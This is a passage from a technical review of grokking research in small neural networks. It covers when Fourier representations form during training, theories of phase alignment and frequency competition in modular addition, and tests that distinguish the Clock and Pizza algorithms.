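Later work has cast the most doubt on the boundary between the first two phases of training. Swaroop saved each network for addition modulo 97 when it first reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs. At that point, the networks got essentially no unseen pairs right. Swaroop then replaced their weights with clean waves, as in the experiments with corrupted labels. The rebuilt networks got an average of 85.2% of unseen pairs right over 15 runs, so the input and output weights already had largely matching wave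 phases by the end of memorisation.

The networks did not necessarily have a working circuit by then. The reconstruction gives every wave the same strength, so it amplifies weak signals and deletes everything else. When Swaroop kept the strengths and biases that the networks had learned, accuracy at the same stage was only 37% to 63% across the different levels of label noise. The networks learned the frequencies and phases early, before the balance between neurons.

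Sivasankar found the same overlap in transformers trained on S5. In 10 of 20 runs, the neurons agreed on a representation before the network memorised its training pairs at step 900. The score for S5 leaves out one-dimensional representations, so the easily learned sign representation cannot explain this early agreement. For multiplication modulo 113, by contrast, 7 of 20 networks reached the threshold only at or after grokking. These results call for some caution because Sivasankar measured only the first MLP layer. In an earlier experiment on modular addition, removing that layer lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with at least 88 for any other component.

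Eichin and colleagues keep the three phases but revise the explanation of the last one. When they moved the finished embedding and output layers into earlier checkpoints, accuracy improved, but moving other combinations of layers made it worse. They conclude that in the final phase, the network aligns its outer layers with middle layers that formed earlier, as well as removing memorised answers.

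The three phases therefore describe the loss curves well, but they don't correspond to three separate processes. Chughtai and colleagues call the phases partially overlapping, which fits their main run, where the sign representation appeared at epoch 250, in the middle of memorisation.

### Following every candidate

To calculate restricted and excluded loss at earlier checkpoints, researchers use the key representations they found in the finished network. These measures therefore miss representations that the network used for a while and then dropped, as the small S5 networks did with the sign representation. They also cannot show during a run which representations will matter.

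The structure can also change in other ways. Eichin and colleagues examined which training examples most influenced each prediction in their transformer. Soon after memorisation, the strongest influences came from examples whose answers differed from the prediction by a multiple of 2. This period of 2 grew steadily longer later in training. Searching only for the final pattern would have missed the earlier one.

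The solution is to track every candidate representation from the start of training and to fix the rule for onset in advance. Chughtai and colleagues already do the first for S5 by plotting curves for all six nontrivial representations. Sivasankar does both, ranking the candidates again at every checkpoint. This is easy for S5, but for C113 the baseline has to be the best of the 56 frequencies in an untrained network, not the average.

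The same approach works for restricted loss. At each checkpoint, a researcher can compute it twice, once with the representations that are above their baselines then and once with the final network's set. Where the two curves differ, the network was relying on representations it later abandoned or had not yet learned the ones it would eventually use. A third curve for randomly chosen frequencies would show how much of the improvement comes from filtering alone.

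### Measures that do not depend on the algorithm

All of these methods require a list of representations, and no such list exists for most tasks. Nanda and colleagues therefore called for task-independent progress measures, and researchers have since proposed several.

Chou and colleagues measure how well a network's last hidden layer separates the possible answers. They project its activations onto random directions and find the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear rule can still tell the answers apart at least half the time. This number falls as the answers become easier to separate. Across modular addition, S5 and a parity task, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training pairs came before grokking began, compared with 5% to 50% on unseen pairs. The hidden layer therefore improved throughout the plateau, consistent with the Fourier measures, but the size of the early improvement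 varied widely between tasks and architectures.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measure how neurons share information. For a set Z of n groups of neurons with entropy H, they compute

Ω = (n − 2)H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)].

A positive value means that the groups mostly repeat the same information (redundancy), and a negative value means that they jointly carry information that no group carries alone (synergy). In networks trained on addition modulo 97, this measure gave a different set of phases: feature learning, emergence and decoupling. With a weight decay of 0.1 instead of 2, synergy collapsed and then recovered between emergence and decoupling, which added two phases. The number of phases depends on both the measure and the training settings.

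Clauw and colleagues also suggest that an early peak in synergy could predict whether a network will grok, though they tested only a few settings. Another candidate predictor is a measure of curvature, which *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tracks during training. In one run on subtraction modulo 97, this measure started to rise at step 2,000 and the network grokked at step 3,600. In a much slower run, the rise began about 400,000 steps before grokking.

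Such a lead is weaker evidence than it looks. In all 179 of Sivasankar's runs that grokked, the network memorised its training pairs first, so anything that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking. For every task, memorisation led grokking by a wider average margin than the neurons' agreement did. Sivasankar presented the agreement between neurons as a cause and early predictor of grokking in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew both claims in the revised version. Within a task, the time when the neurons agreed correlated only weakly with the time of grokking (rank correlation 0.18).

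A better test is whether a measure stays flat in networks that memorise but never generalise. The curvature measure only partly passes this test, since it grew to 30 to 50 times its baseline in control runs that never grokked.

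## Checking the timing against theories of training

A training curve shows when a representation appeared, but not why the network learned it instead of another, or whether training should produce the gap between two layers. Since 2023, researchers have derived equations for how the weights of small networks change during training. These equations predict which representation each MLP neuron will learn and how quickly, so researchers can check the measured curves against them.

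A February 2026 study by He and colleagues gives the most detailed account for modular addition. Its main network adds modulo 23 with 512 ReLU neurons. Most of the experiments train on all 529 pairs, which removes grokking but makes the weights easier to follow. A trained neuron's input weight for the number j is α cos(wj + φ), and its output weight for the answer j is β cos(wj + ψ), so one frequency (w), two magnitudes (α and β) and two phases (φ and ψ) describe the neuron.

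Phase alignment is the doubling of the shift, ψ = 2φ. Phase symmetry is the even spread of phases around the circle within each neuron cluster. The magnitudes within each cluster are also nearly equal.

### How spread-out phases cancel the difference term

The cancellation is easiest to follow with squaring neurons of magnitude 1, whose activation expands to

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = 1 + cos(w(a−b)) + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) + ½cos(2wa + 2φ) + ½cos(2wb + 2φ).

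The neuron-logit map multiplies this by the output weight for each answer c, cos(wc + 2φ), and sums the results over the cluster.

The difference term becomes cos(w(a−b)) × cos(wc + 2φ). The first factor is the same for every neuron in the cluster, because subtracting one phase from the other removes φ. The second factor varies with φ and sums to zero when the phases are evenly spread. For example, five neurons with phases of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288° have output weights of 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81 for the answer c = 0. These weights sum to zero, so the five contributions cancel for any value of a − b.

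The sum term survives because 2φ appears in both of its factors:

cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) × cos(wc + 2φ) = ½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ).

The first part no longer contains φ, so it has the same value in every neuron. The second part cancels across the cluster.

This removes the wave in a − b. The waves in 2a and 2b leave ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c)), which equals ½cos(w(a−b))cos(w(a+b−c)). Adding this to the surviving sum term gives cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b−c)), the expression that Pearce and colleagues obtained from five neurons. At a single frequency, a − b can no longer favour a wrong answer, but it still determines how strongly the cluster supports the right one.

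For neurons that square their input, only the terms in 2φ and 4φ have to average out. A ReLU also passes on half its input unchanged, which adds terms in φ and 3φ. He et al. measured the average sine and cosine of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ in a trained cluster and found them all close to zero. Five is the smallest number of equally spaced phases for which all four terms cancel.

To test how much the spread matters, He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons with ideal waves and restricted the range of φ. The middle column below is a separate calculation of how much of the difference term should remain, using |sin L|/L for a range of L radians:

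| Range of input phases | Difference term left over | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 72° | 76% | 4.82 |
| 144° | 23% | 0.0020 |
| 216° | 16% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 288° | 19% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 360° | 0% | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The losses follow the same order as the leftovers, even where widening the range from 216° to 288° makes the network worse. With the narrowest range, the loss is higher than the 3.14 expected from guessing.

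### Competition between frequencies

At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain every frequency. He and colleagues give each frequency its own magnitudes and its own misalignment, D = 2φ − ψ. While the weights are small, the network assigns almost the same probability to every answer, and each frequency in each neuron changes almost independently of the rest. For squaring neurons trained on all pairs, the equations are

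dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

They describe gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. (Two versions of the third equation in the paper have a minus sign before α²/β, but the derivation gives a plus.)

In the first two equations, the input magnitude α and the output magnitude β each grow faster when the other is large. Both grow fastest when the phases align, because cos D is then 1. If D starts above 90°, cos D is negative and the magnitudes shrink at first. Meanwhile, D moves towards zero under the third equation, and the magnitudes start to grow once D falls below 90°.

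Because growth speeds up as the weights get larger, a small initial advantage becomes a large one. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start perfectly aligned, with α = √2β, and one starts 10% larger. The equations then reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ². The larger frequency is twice the size of the other by the time it has grown tenfold, and 11 times the size by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

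He and colleagues call this a lottery-ticket mechanism because each frequency's random starting values act as its ticket. The frequency with large starting magnitudes and a small misalignment usually comes to dominate the neuron. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already described modular addition as a competition. The equations from He and colleagues describe the competition inside a single neuron.

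Initialisation also explains the even spread of phases. In the simplified equations, phases that start out uniformly distributed stay that way. Training only has to match each neuron's output phase to its input phase, so the neurons do not need to coordinate to cover the circle.

### How input and output weights grow together

Under these equations, α² − 2β² and α²β sin D stay constant. The first ties the growth of the input weights to that of the output weights. If both magnitudes start at the same small value κ, then α² = 2β² − κ², and α settles at about 1.41 times β.

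The second constant links the phases' alignment to the weights' growth, because sin D can fall only if α²β rises by the same factor. Since α²β is a product of three magnitudes, each one needs to grow only a little. For sin D to fall tenfold, β has to reach 1.81κ and α has to reach 2.35κ. The phases therefore line up while the weights are still close to their starting size.

The time this takes is proportional to 1/κ, so halving the initial scale doubles the time. The equations use the total loss over the table. The experiments use the average loss, which slows every change by a factor of p² but leaves the order of events the same.

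### Three stages of grokking

He and colleagues also trained a network on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2, and it grokked. They tracked the misalignment of each neuron's strongest frequency, the size of the weights and how far each neuron concentrated on one frequency. They measured this concentration with the inverse participation ratio, Σx⁴/(Σx²)², where x are the Fourier coefficients of a neuron's weights. The ratio equals 1 when only one coefficient is nonzero. Because a sine and a cosine count as two coefficients, a neuron with a single frequency can score from 0.5 to 1, depending on its phase.

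They divide the run into three stages:

1. **Memorisation, until about step 2,200.** Reducing the loss is the dominant force. All the frequencies in a neuron grow, at different speeds, and the phases of the strongest ones become roughly aligned. The result is a Fourier solution with enough noise in it to fit only the training pairs.
2. **First generalisation stage, until about step 10,000.** The loss still pushes the weights to grow, while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies. The test loss falls sharply.
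3. **Second generalisation stage.** The training loss is close to zero, so weight decay takes over. The weights shrink and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

Test accuracy reached about 70% during memorisation because the network had memorised the mirror images of most test pairs. It applies the same weights to both inputs, so it must give 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 the same answer. With three quarters of the table in the training set, about 72% of the test pairs have a mirror image there. The network failed completely on the other test pairs, so it had not yet generalised. In a network of this kind, researchers should therefore exclude test pairs whose mirror image is in the training set before dating when generalisation begins.

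The network also memorised mirrored training pairs first. Around step 1,000, its accuracy on training pairs without a mirror image in the training set dropped to zero, then recovered by the end of memorisation.

This account agrees with Swaroop's finding that much of the phase structure exists by the end of memorisation. It differs from Nanda and colleagues' phases, in which the transformer's weights shrank while the circuit was forming. In He and colleagues' network, the weights kept growing until about step 10,000, even as the test loss fell. A shrinking weight norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a circuit is forming.

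### Proofs and observations

The parts of this account have different kinds of support:

| Finding | Support | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified neurons give the right answer the highest logit | Proof | Squaring neurons, aligned and evenly spread phases, equal magnitudes, every frequency equally represented |
| A neuron that starts with one frequency keeps it | Proof | Squaring neurons, small initial weights, all pairs, early training |
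| The output phase approaches twice the input phase | Proof for simplified equations without error terms | Squaring neurons, initial scale approaching zero, all pairs |
| The best-aligned frequency wins | Proof, with high probability | Squaring neurons, small and equal starting magnitudes, all pairs |
| A larger starting magnitude helps a frequency win | Observation | Small random initial weights, all pairs |
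| ReLU neurons mostly keep their frequency | Observation, and a calculation for one gradient step | Single-frequency start, all pairs; large p for the calculation |
| Grokking has three stages | Observation | ReLU neurons, 75% of pairs, weight decay |

The ReLU calculation shows that the theory fits real networks only approximately because each gradient step also pushes a neuron towards multiples of its main frequency. According to the formula, the push on output weights towards double the main frequency is one fifth as strong as the push towards the main frequency itself. This may be the source of the doubled key frequencies in Chughtai and colleagues' C113 networks without attention.

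Input weights receive a push only towards odd multiples of the main frequency. The push towards three times that frequency is 60% as strong as the main push, but the trained input weights in He and colleagues' networks fit cosines almost perfectly, so a single step does not determine their final shape. Swaroop's networks ended with near-square waves instead, and an ideal square wave contains only odd multiples of its main frequency.

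Some ReLU neurons may never settle on a frequency. Besides the neuron that becomes permanently inactive, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* describes one that stays active but memorises a single entry of the table. Its weights grow without limit while each frequency's share of their energy approaches 2/(p − 1), or 1.8% for p = 113, so the neuron has no onset date for any representation. In a one-neuron network without weight decay, random initial weights lead to this outcome with positive probability.

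The June 2026 proof for finite groups by He and colleagues includes a general form of phase alignment. In each neuron, the matrix of output coefficients becomes proportional to the product of the two matrices of input coefficients. For cyclic groups, the coefficients are complex numbers, so multiplying them adds their phases.

For groups in which the order of combining elements does not matter, they also proved that the initially dominant representation almost surely wins and that every nontrivial representation has an equal chance of winning. S5 is not such a group, so these results do not explain why its networks favour the sign and standard representations.

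### Deriving the waves from the training data

*Probability-Signature Dynamics*, from October 2026, objects that earlier analyses of this kind assume the Fourier basis. In one such analysis, He and colleagues write the weights as waves from the start, because reverse engineering had already found waves in trained networks. The newer paper derives the waves from statistics of the training data.

For each first input x, the analysis builds a table of the probability that the second input is y and the answer is z. In modular addition, the only nonzero entries are those where z = x + y, so multiplying a list of numbers by the table shifts the list by x places and scales it by a constant. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency. The waves are therefore eigenvectors of all p tables, and for small weights the main terms of the gradient act on each frequency separately.

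The objection does not make the earlier proofs circular, because any list of p numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so writing the weights that way assumes nothing about what training will do. He and colleagues then derive from the gradient that the frequencies are independent. But researchers can use the newer method to find which functions to try on an unfamiliar task, which they can't do with the earlier one.

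*Probability-Signature Dynamics* demonstrates this on XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit, for the numbers 0 to 63. The shared eigenvectors are the Hadamard basis, a set of functions that take only the values +1 and −1. In the trained networks, many neurons each concentrated on a single function from this basis. However, XOR is also a group operation, so representation theory gives the same functions. A harder test would use an operation with no known group structure, where the method would work only if the tables still shared eigenvectors.

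#### Weight decay as a threshold

For modular addition, the newer equations resemble He and colleagues' but allow different weights for the two inputs. If u, v and w are a neuron's complex coefficients at one frequency for the first input, the second input and the output, then

du/dt = Cwv̄ − λu, dv/dt = Cwū − λv and dw/dt = Cuv − λw,

where λ is the weight decay, C is a constant and a bar means the complex conjugate. As the coefficients grow, the phase of w approaches the sum of the phases of u and v. When the two inputs share their weights, this is the doubled phase again.

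Weight decay, represented by the λ terms, filters neurons by the starting size of their coefficients. If the three coefficients have the same size r and their phases are aligned, r changes at the rate Cr² − λr. It grows if it starts above λ/C and shrinks to zero if it starts below.

In experiments on addition modulo 113, with 2,000 neurons and wrong labels on 10% of the training pairs, most neurons did shrink towards zero. The few that grew were concentrated on one frequency. Without weight decay, the network memorised every label and got no unseen pairs right. With weight decay of 0.0001, it still memorised the wrong labels but generalised almost perfectly, and at 0.0005 it generalised without memorising them. At 0.001 it failed to learn.

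The paper also tests the prediction about individual neurons by starting a real network and the simplified equations from identical weights and comparing the frequencies they end with. Only about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93% of those had the one the equations predicted. The test was small, with 50 neurons and addition modulo 7. There were just three possible frequencies, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

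The analysis covers smooth activation functions and the largest terms of the gradient, and the paper does not claim that the approximation holds throughout training. The analysis agrees with He and colleagues about which activation functions work. The important term comes from the function's curvature at zero. A straight line has no curvature there, and neither does tanh, an S-shaped function whose networks generalised poorly. ReLU networks generalise well, but the derivation does not apply to them because ReLU has a corner at zero instead of a smooth curve.

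### Margins, steps and separate groups

In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explained the waves by asking which weights, under a limit on their size, give the right answer the largest lead, or margin. Their theorem for modular addition requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113. Chughtai and colleagues' C113 networks without attention have 128 neurons, so the theorem does not cover them, even though they learned sparse frequencies.

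A theory of the best final weights does not predict when they will appear. He et al. connect it to training by showing that, while the weights are small, reducing the standard loss amounts to increasing the average gap between the right answer's logit and the mean logit. Margin maximisation therefore describes the direction of early training as well as a possible end point.

Two theories from 2025 predict the order of events in training. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues divide neurons into dormant and active ones. Dormant neurons move towards the most useful feature, while active ones reduce the remaining error. As a result, networks should learn representations in steps. This plausibly explains the S5 run, where the sign representation appeared long before the standard one.

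Tian's *A Framework on Dynamics of Feature Emergence and Delayed Generalization* proposes three stages: lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning. The equations for separate neurons in He et al. correspond most closely to the second stage. In the third, neurons interact, so features that some have already learned can affect what the others learn.

Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning Words in Groups*, found something similar for general groups. They trained networks on expressions such as aba⁻¹ as well as ordinary products. For ordinary products, the neurons divided into sets, one for each representation, and each set then evolved almost as a separate network. Most of their experiments minimise squared error, which splits exactly into a separate part for each representation, unlike the cross-entropy loss used in the founding experiments. With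 cross-entropy, a representation that already gives the right answers weakens the gradient for all the others, so the onset of one can delay the next.

### What to expect in the curves

In a network with one hidden layer, the theory predicts almost no lag between the input and output weights. If the magnitudes α and β both start at κ and β grows twentyfold, they pass half their final values at almost the same moment, as long as the equations hold. The neurons' ρ(ab) terms appear along with the input weights, and the unwanted a − b terms cancel from the logits as the output phases align. The simultaneous curves in Chughtai and colleagues' S5 network are consistent with this, although the equations describe addition.

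The theory also predicts that phases will align before one frequency dominates. A measure of concentration, such as the Gini coefficient, should therefore rise after a measure of misalignment falls. With widely spaced checkpoints, the two may seem to change together, as they do in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. Tracking sin D for every candidate frequency would reveal the earlier phase alignment.

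Predictions about the order of events are more reliable than predictions of when they happen. The rule that onset time is proportional to 1/κ assumes ordinary gradient descent, in which small gradients produce small steps. AdamW rescales its steps, so small initial weights don't necessarily slow training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports experiments with Adam in which smaller initial weights could shorten training.

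Training loss is also a poor guide to when a representation starts to form. In the same paper, the loss on randomly mislabelled pairs initially falls faster than on correct ones. Each answer appears only once in a row of an addition table, but random labels repeat. The network can use the same weights to reduce the loss on two pairs that share an input and a label, without learning a general rule.

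### From two-layer networks to transformers

These proofs and derivations apply to networks with one hidden layer. The clearest sign that they do not transfer directly to a transformer is how few frequencies it learns. If 512 neurons chose independently among 56 equally likely frequencies, the chance that at least one frequency would have no neuron is only about 0.6%. He and colleagues' network does cover every frequency, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer, with the same number of neurons, uses only five.

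Its neurons therefore cannot have run 512 separate lotteries. The shared embedding is a likely reason. In He and colleagues' main network, each neuron has its own weight for every input number, but all the neurons in the transformer depend on the same 128-number embeddings. If a frequency disappears from those embeddings, no neuron can use it. This would also explain why McCracken and colleagues' networks with a single hidden layer learned every frequency only when they had no trainable embedding, but the theories here do not prove this explanation.

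The shared embedding also keeps the theory from predicting whether the embeddings or the input weights change first. The two merge in the two-layer network that the equations describe, but attention separates them in a transformer. The theory therefore neither explains nor contradicts Eichin and colleagues' finding that the embedding starts to matter late. In the equations, each neuron also receives a simple sum of waves, whereas attention multiplies some of the waves before they reach the neurons.

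The final structure carries over better than the training dynamics. In the weighted sums that determine the transformer's logits, the a − b terms nearly vanish, as they should if each cluster's phases are well spread. A researcher could test the dynamics by measuring the phases of each neuron's ρ(a) term, ρ(b) term and column in the neuron-logit map at every checkpoint. If the two-layer account applies, the column's phase should approach the sum of the other two before the neuron concentrates on a single frequency.

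## Ruling out other algorithms for modular addition

A network's frequencies and phases do not show where it multiplies the waves from a and b. In a transformer, attention can multiply them before they reach the MLP, or the ReLUs can do all the multiplying afterwards. In both cases the embeddings form circles, the neurons fall into the same frequency clusters and the logits peak at c = a + b. To tell which algorithm a network uses, a researcher needs a measurement that would differ between the candidate algorithms.

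### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named two candidate algorithms, Clock and Pizza. Clock is the Fourier multiplication algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Their Model B has ordinary attention. Model A has constant attention weights, so its attention layer can only add the vectors for a and b. They concluded that Model B uses Clock and Model A uses Pizza.

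Both algorithms place a and b on a circle. Clock multiplies their sines and cosines to find the summed angle, and gives each answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). Zhong and colleagues attribute the multiplication to attention. Pizza replaces it with an average:

1. Take the midpoint of the two points, which is cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
2. Double the midpoint's angle but keep its distance from the centre. This gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)).
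3. Combine the result with cos wc and sin wc to get the score |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices. A midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, because cos(w(a−b)/2) can be negative. Doubling the midpoint's angle removes this ambiguity, because the two sides differ by a half turn, which becomes a full turn when doubled.

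Step 2 needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLUs give an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained networks use more neurons than this minimum. In a network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons used for a single circle, and their weighted sum closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle.

### One pair in both algorithms

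In the earlier example of 3 + 6 mod 7 at frequency 1, Clock gives the right answer, 2, a score of 1 and the next-highest-scoring answers 0.62.

Pizza averages the same two points, (−0.901, 0.434) and (0.623, −0.782), to get (−0.139, −0.174), which is only 0.22 from the centre. The absolute values then give

- a first coordinate of |−0.139| − |−0.174| = −0.035
- a second coordinate of (|−0.139 − 0.174| − |−0.139 + 0.174|)/√2 = 0.196.

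The score for c is −0.035 cos(wc) + 0.196 sin(wc), which is 0.199 for the right answer and 0.131 for the highest-scoring wrong answer. Pizza also gets the sum right, but its margin is 0.07 instead of 0.38.

Other pairs with the same sum show the disagreement more clearly. The table uses the exact score formulas:

| Pair | a − b | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
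| 4 + 5 | −1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | −2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | −3 | 1 | 0.22 |

Pizza's score falls as the two inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle. It therefore needs several frequencies, because pairs that score weakly at one can score strongly at another. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by reducing Model A's embeddings to one circle at a time. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, with errors at particular values of a − b. The Pizza formula explained at least 99.18% of the variance of the resulting logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

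### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

Zhong and colleagues turned the disagreement into two tests that a computer can run on any trained network.

**Gradient symmetricity** measures whether changing the embedding of a affects a logit in the same way as changing the embedding of b. The score is the cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b, averaged over triples (a, b, c), where Q is the logit for answer c and E_a and E_b are the embeddings of a and b. Pizza's logits depend only on E_a + E_b, so the two gradients are identical and the score is 1. For the Clock formula, the gradients point at the angles w(c−b) and w(c−a), so their cosine similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero over all pairs (a, b).

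Model A scored 0.994 and Model B scored 0.334, so Model B is far from Pizza but is not an ideal Clock either. Model A's score is less informative than it looks. With constant attention, only the skip connection treats the two inputs differently, so the architecture almost guarantees a score near 1.

**Distance irrelevance** is the average standard deviation of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by that logit's standard deviation over all pairs. Pizza should score 0, because a − b determines the right answer's logit. Zhong and colleagues treat values up to 0.4 as typical of Pizza and higher values as typical of Clock. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Squaring these values shows that a − b accounts for at most 97% of the logit's variance in Model A and at most 28% in Model B.

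The distance irrelevance score is undefined for an ideal Clock, because an ideal Clock gives every right answer the same logit and both standard deviations in the ratio are zero. A high score in a real network reflects the remaining variation in those logits, which may be very small.

#### How attention and width change the results

To move gradually between the two models, Zhong and colleagues replaced each attention matrix M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones. The attention rate α is 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. (A later paper by Yip and colleagues describes this scale the other way round.)

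One-layer transformers of width 128 had Pizza-like scores at low attention rates and Clock-like scores at high rates, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to cross the boundary. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues trained a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention that scored 0.995 for gradient symmetricity and 0.156 for distance irrelevance. It is a Pizza by their criteria, so ordinary attention does not guarantee a Clock.

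These results cover only networks with nearly perfect circles in their embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The excluded networks may also have circles that the plots didn't show. In a network trained modulo 91, McCracken and colleagues found that plotting two principal components produces a circle if they have the same frequency and a tangled curve if they don't.

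The algorithm can also change during training. In one transformer with ordinary attention, the logits depended on a − b in a Pizza-like way early in training, but this dependence gradually faded. Plotting the embedding's share at each frequency over training could miss such a change, because the network can start using the same frequencies differently.

#### A network that fails the tests' assumption

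Zhong and colleagues also trained networks without attention that concatenate the two embeddings instead of adding them. These networks had very high distance irrelevance, as expected of a Clock, although they don't multiply the embeddings together before the ReLU.

The same ReLU operation can produce either the Clock or the Pizza formula, depending on each neuron's phases for the two inputs, φ and ψ. If φ and ψ vary independently and evenly across the cluster, the unwanted waves average out and leave exactly the Clock formula. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, some waves that depend on a − b survive, and the sum is the Pizza formula.

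In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reached the same conclusion from trained networks. They computed gradient symmetricity over all 59³ triples and distance irrelevance over all 59² input pairs. Zhong and colleagues had computed gradient symmetricity over only 100 random triples. Networks that add their embeddings were at the Pizza end of both scales, and networks that concatenate them were near the Clock end. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the tests mainly detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal.

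The scores of transformers with ordinary and constant attention overlapped on both tests. The distance between their score distributions, which would be zero if the distributions were identical, was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. The two kinds of transformer therefore respond quite differently to changes in their embeddings, but are more similar in how much their right-answer logits depend on a − b.

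### A cluster of neurons as an integral

Zhong and colleagues ran Model A's MLP on every input and showed that it doubles the angle. This treats the MLP as a black box, because it doesn't show how the weights produce the output. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derived the output from the weights in *Modular addition without black-boxes*.

Their main network is also a transformer with constant attention and 512 neurons, trained modulo 59. Each neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase φ. The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is the same for every neuron in a cluster, so it can be set aside. What remains is a sum over neurons that approximates an integral over phase:

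∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π.

Let x = w(a+b)/2 + φ. The ReLU of cos x is a sum of waves that begins 1/π + ½cos x + (2/(3π))cos 2x. The output weight completes two cycles as φ completes one, so only the cos 2x term is nonzero after integration. It contributes π × 2/(3π) = ⅔, and its doubled angle is the one that Pizza needs.

In this interpretation, each neuron corresponds to a rectangle under a curve. The neuron's phase gives the rectangle's position, its weights give the width, and the value of the function at that phase gives the height. Adding neurons improves the approximation, just as adding rectangles does in numerical integration.

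#### The error bound

The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the curve at any phase differs from a rectangle's height by at most twice the distance between that phase and the neuron's own. Adding up this error over all the rectangles, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled, gives a single bound that holds for every a, b and c.

| Key frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
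|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

These are percentages of the integral's average size, so any bound below 100% is better than assuming that the MLP outputs nothing. The bounds are loose but take little computation. Running this MLP on all 3,481 pairs takes roughly 228 million multiplications, while a check that reads each weight once and visits each pair once takes roughly 69,000 steps. Yip and colleagues use this reduction in computation as a measure of understanding, an approach known as compact proofs.

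The bound applies only to the absolute-value half of the ReLU. Yip and colleagues handle the linear half separately because its integral is zero. The bound also leaves out the skip connection, so it does not prove that the network's answers are right.

The bound is loose partly because the phases are unevenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians and a standard deviation of 0.049. These are nearly equal, as they would be if the phases were drawn at random. Even spacing would give a standard deviation of zero. With even spacing and exact doubling, the same argument would give a bound of about 20%.

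Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Those 100 networks had 358 frequency clusters in total. In 82% of the clusters, the integration errors were all below 0.1, compared with an average integral of 0.85. The account therefore fits most, but not all, of these networks.

#### Pizza neurons with Clock logits

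The main network's logits look more like Clock's than Pizza's. The Clock formula explains 98% of their variance and the Pizza formula 86%. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution from the ReLUs' absolute-value half, the Clock formula explained 85% of the variance and the Pizza formula 99%.

The difference comes from a second, weaker wave in each neuron's input. In about 84% of neurons across the 151 networks, the second-strongest frequency is double the main one. These waves are present before the ReLU, so that ReLU does not create them. Their phases make them contribute a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b))cos(w(a+b−c)). This term raises the right answer's score when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where Pizza is weakest.

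A calculation for a single frequency shows that a modest correction is enough to give values close to the measured ones. If the correction is 0.36 times as strong as the main term, the right answer's score ranges from 0.36 to 0.71 instead of from 0 to 1, and the Clock formula explains 98% of the logits' variance while the Pizza formula explains 87%.

Zhong and colleagues had found the same correction in Model A, where it appears as extra circles in the embedding. Removing these circles from the finished network lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. In a similar network after 600 epochs of training, removing one such circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, so the correction may matter more early in training.

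Attention is constant in this network, so it cannot multiply the inputs. A good fit to the Clock formula is therefore not evidence that attention multiplied them.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number belongs to both cosets.

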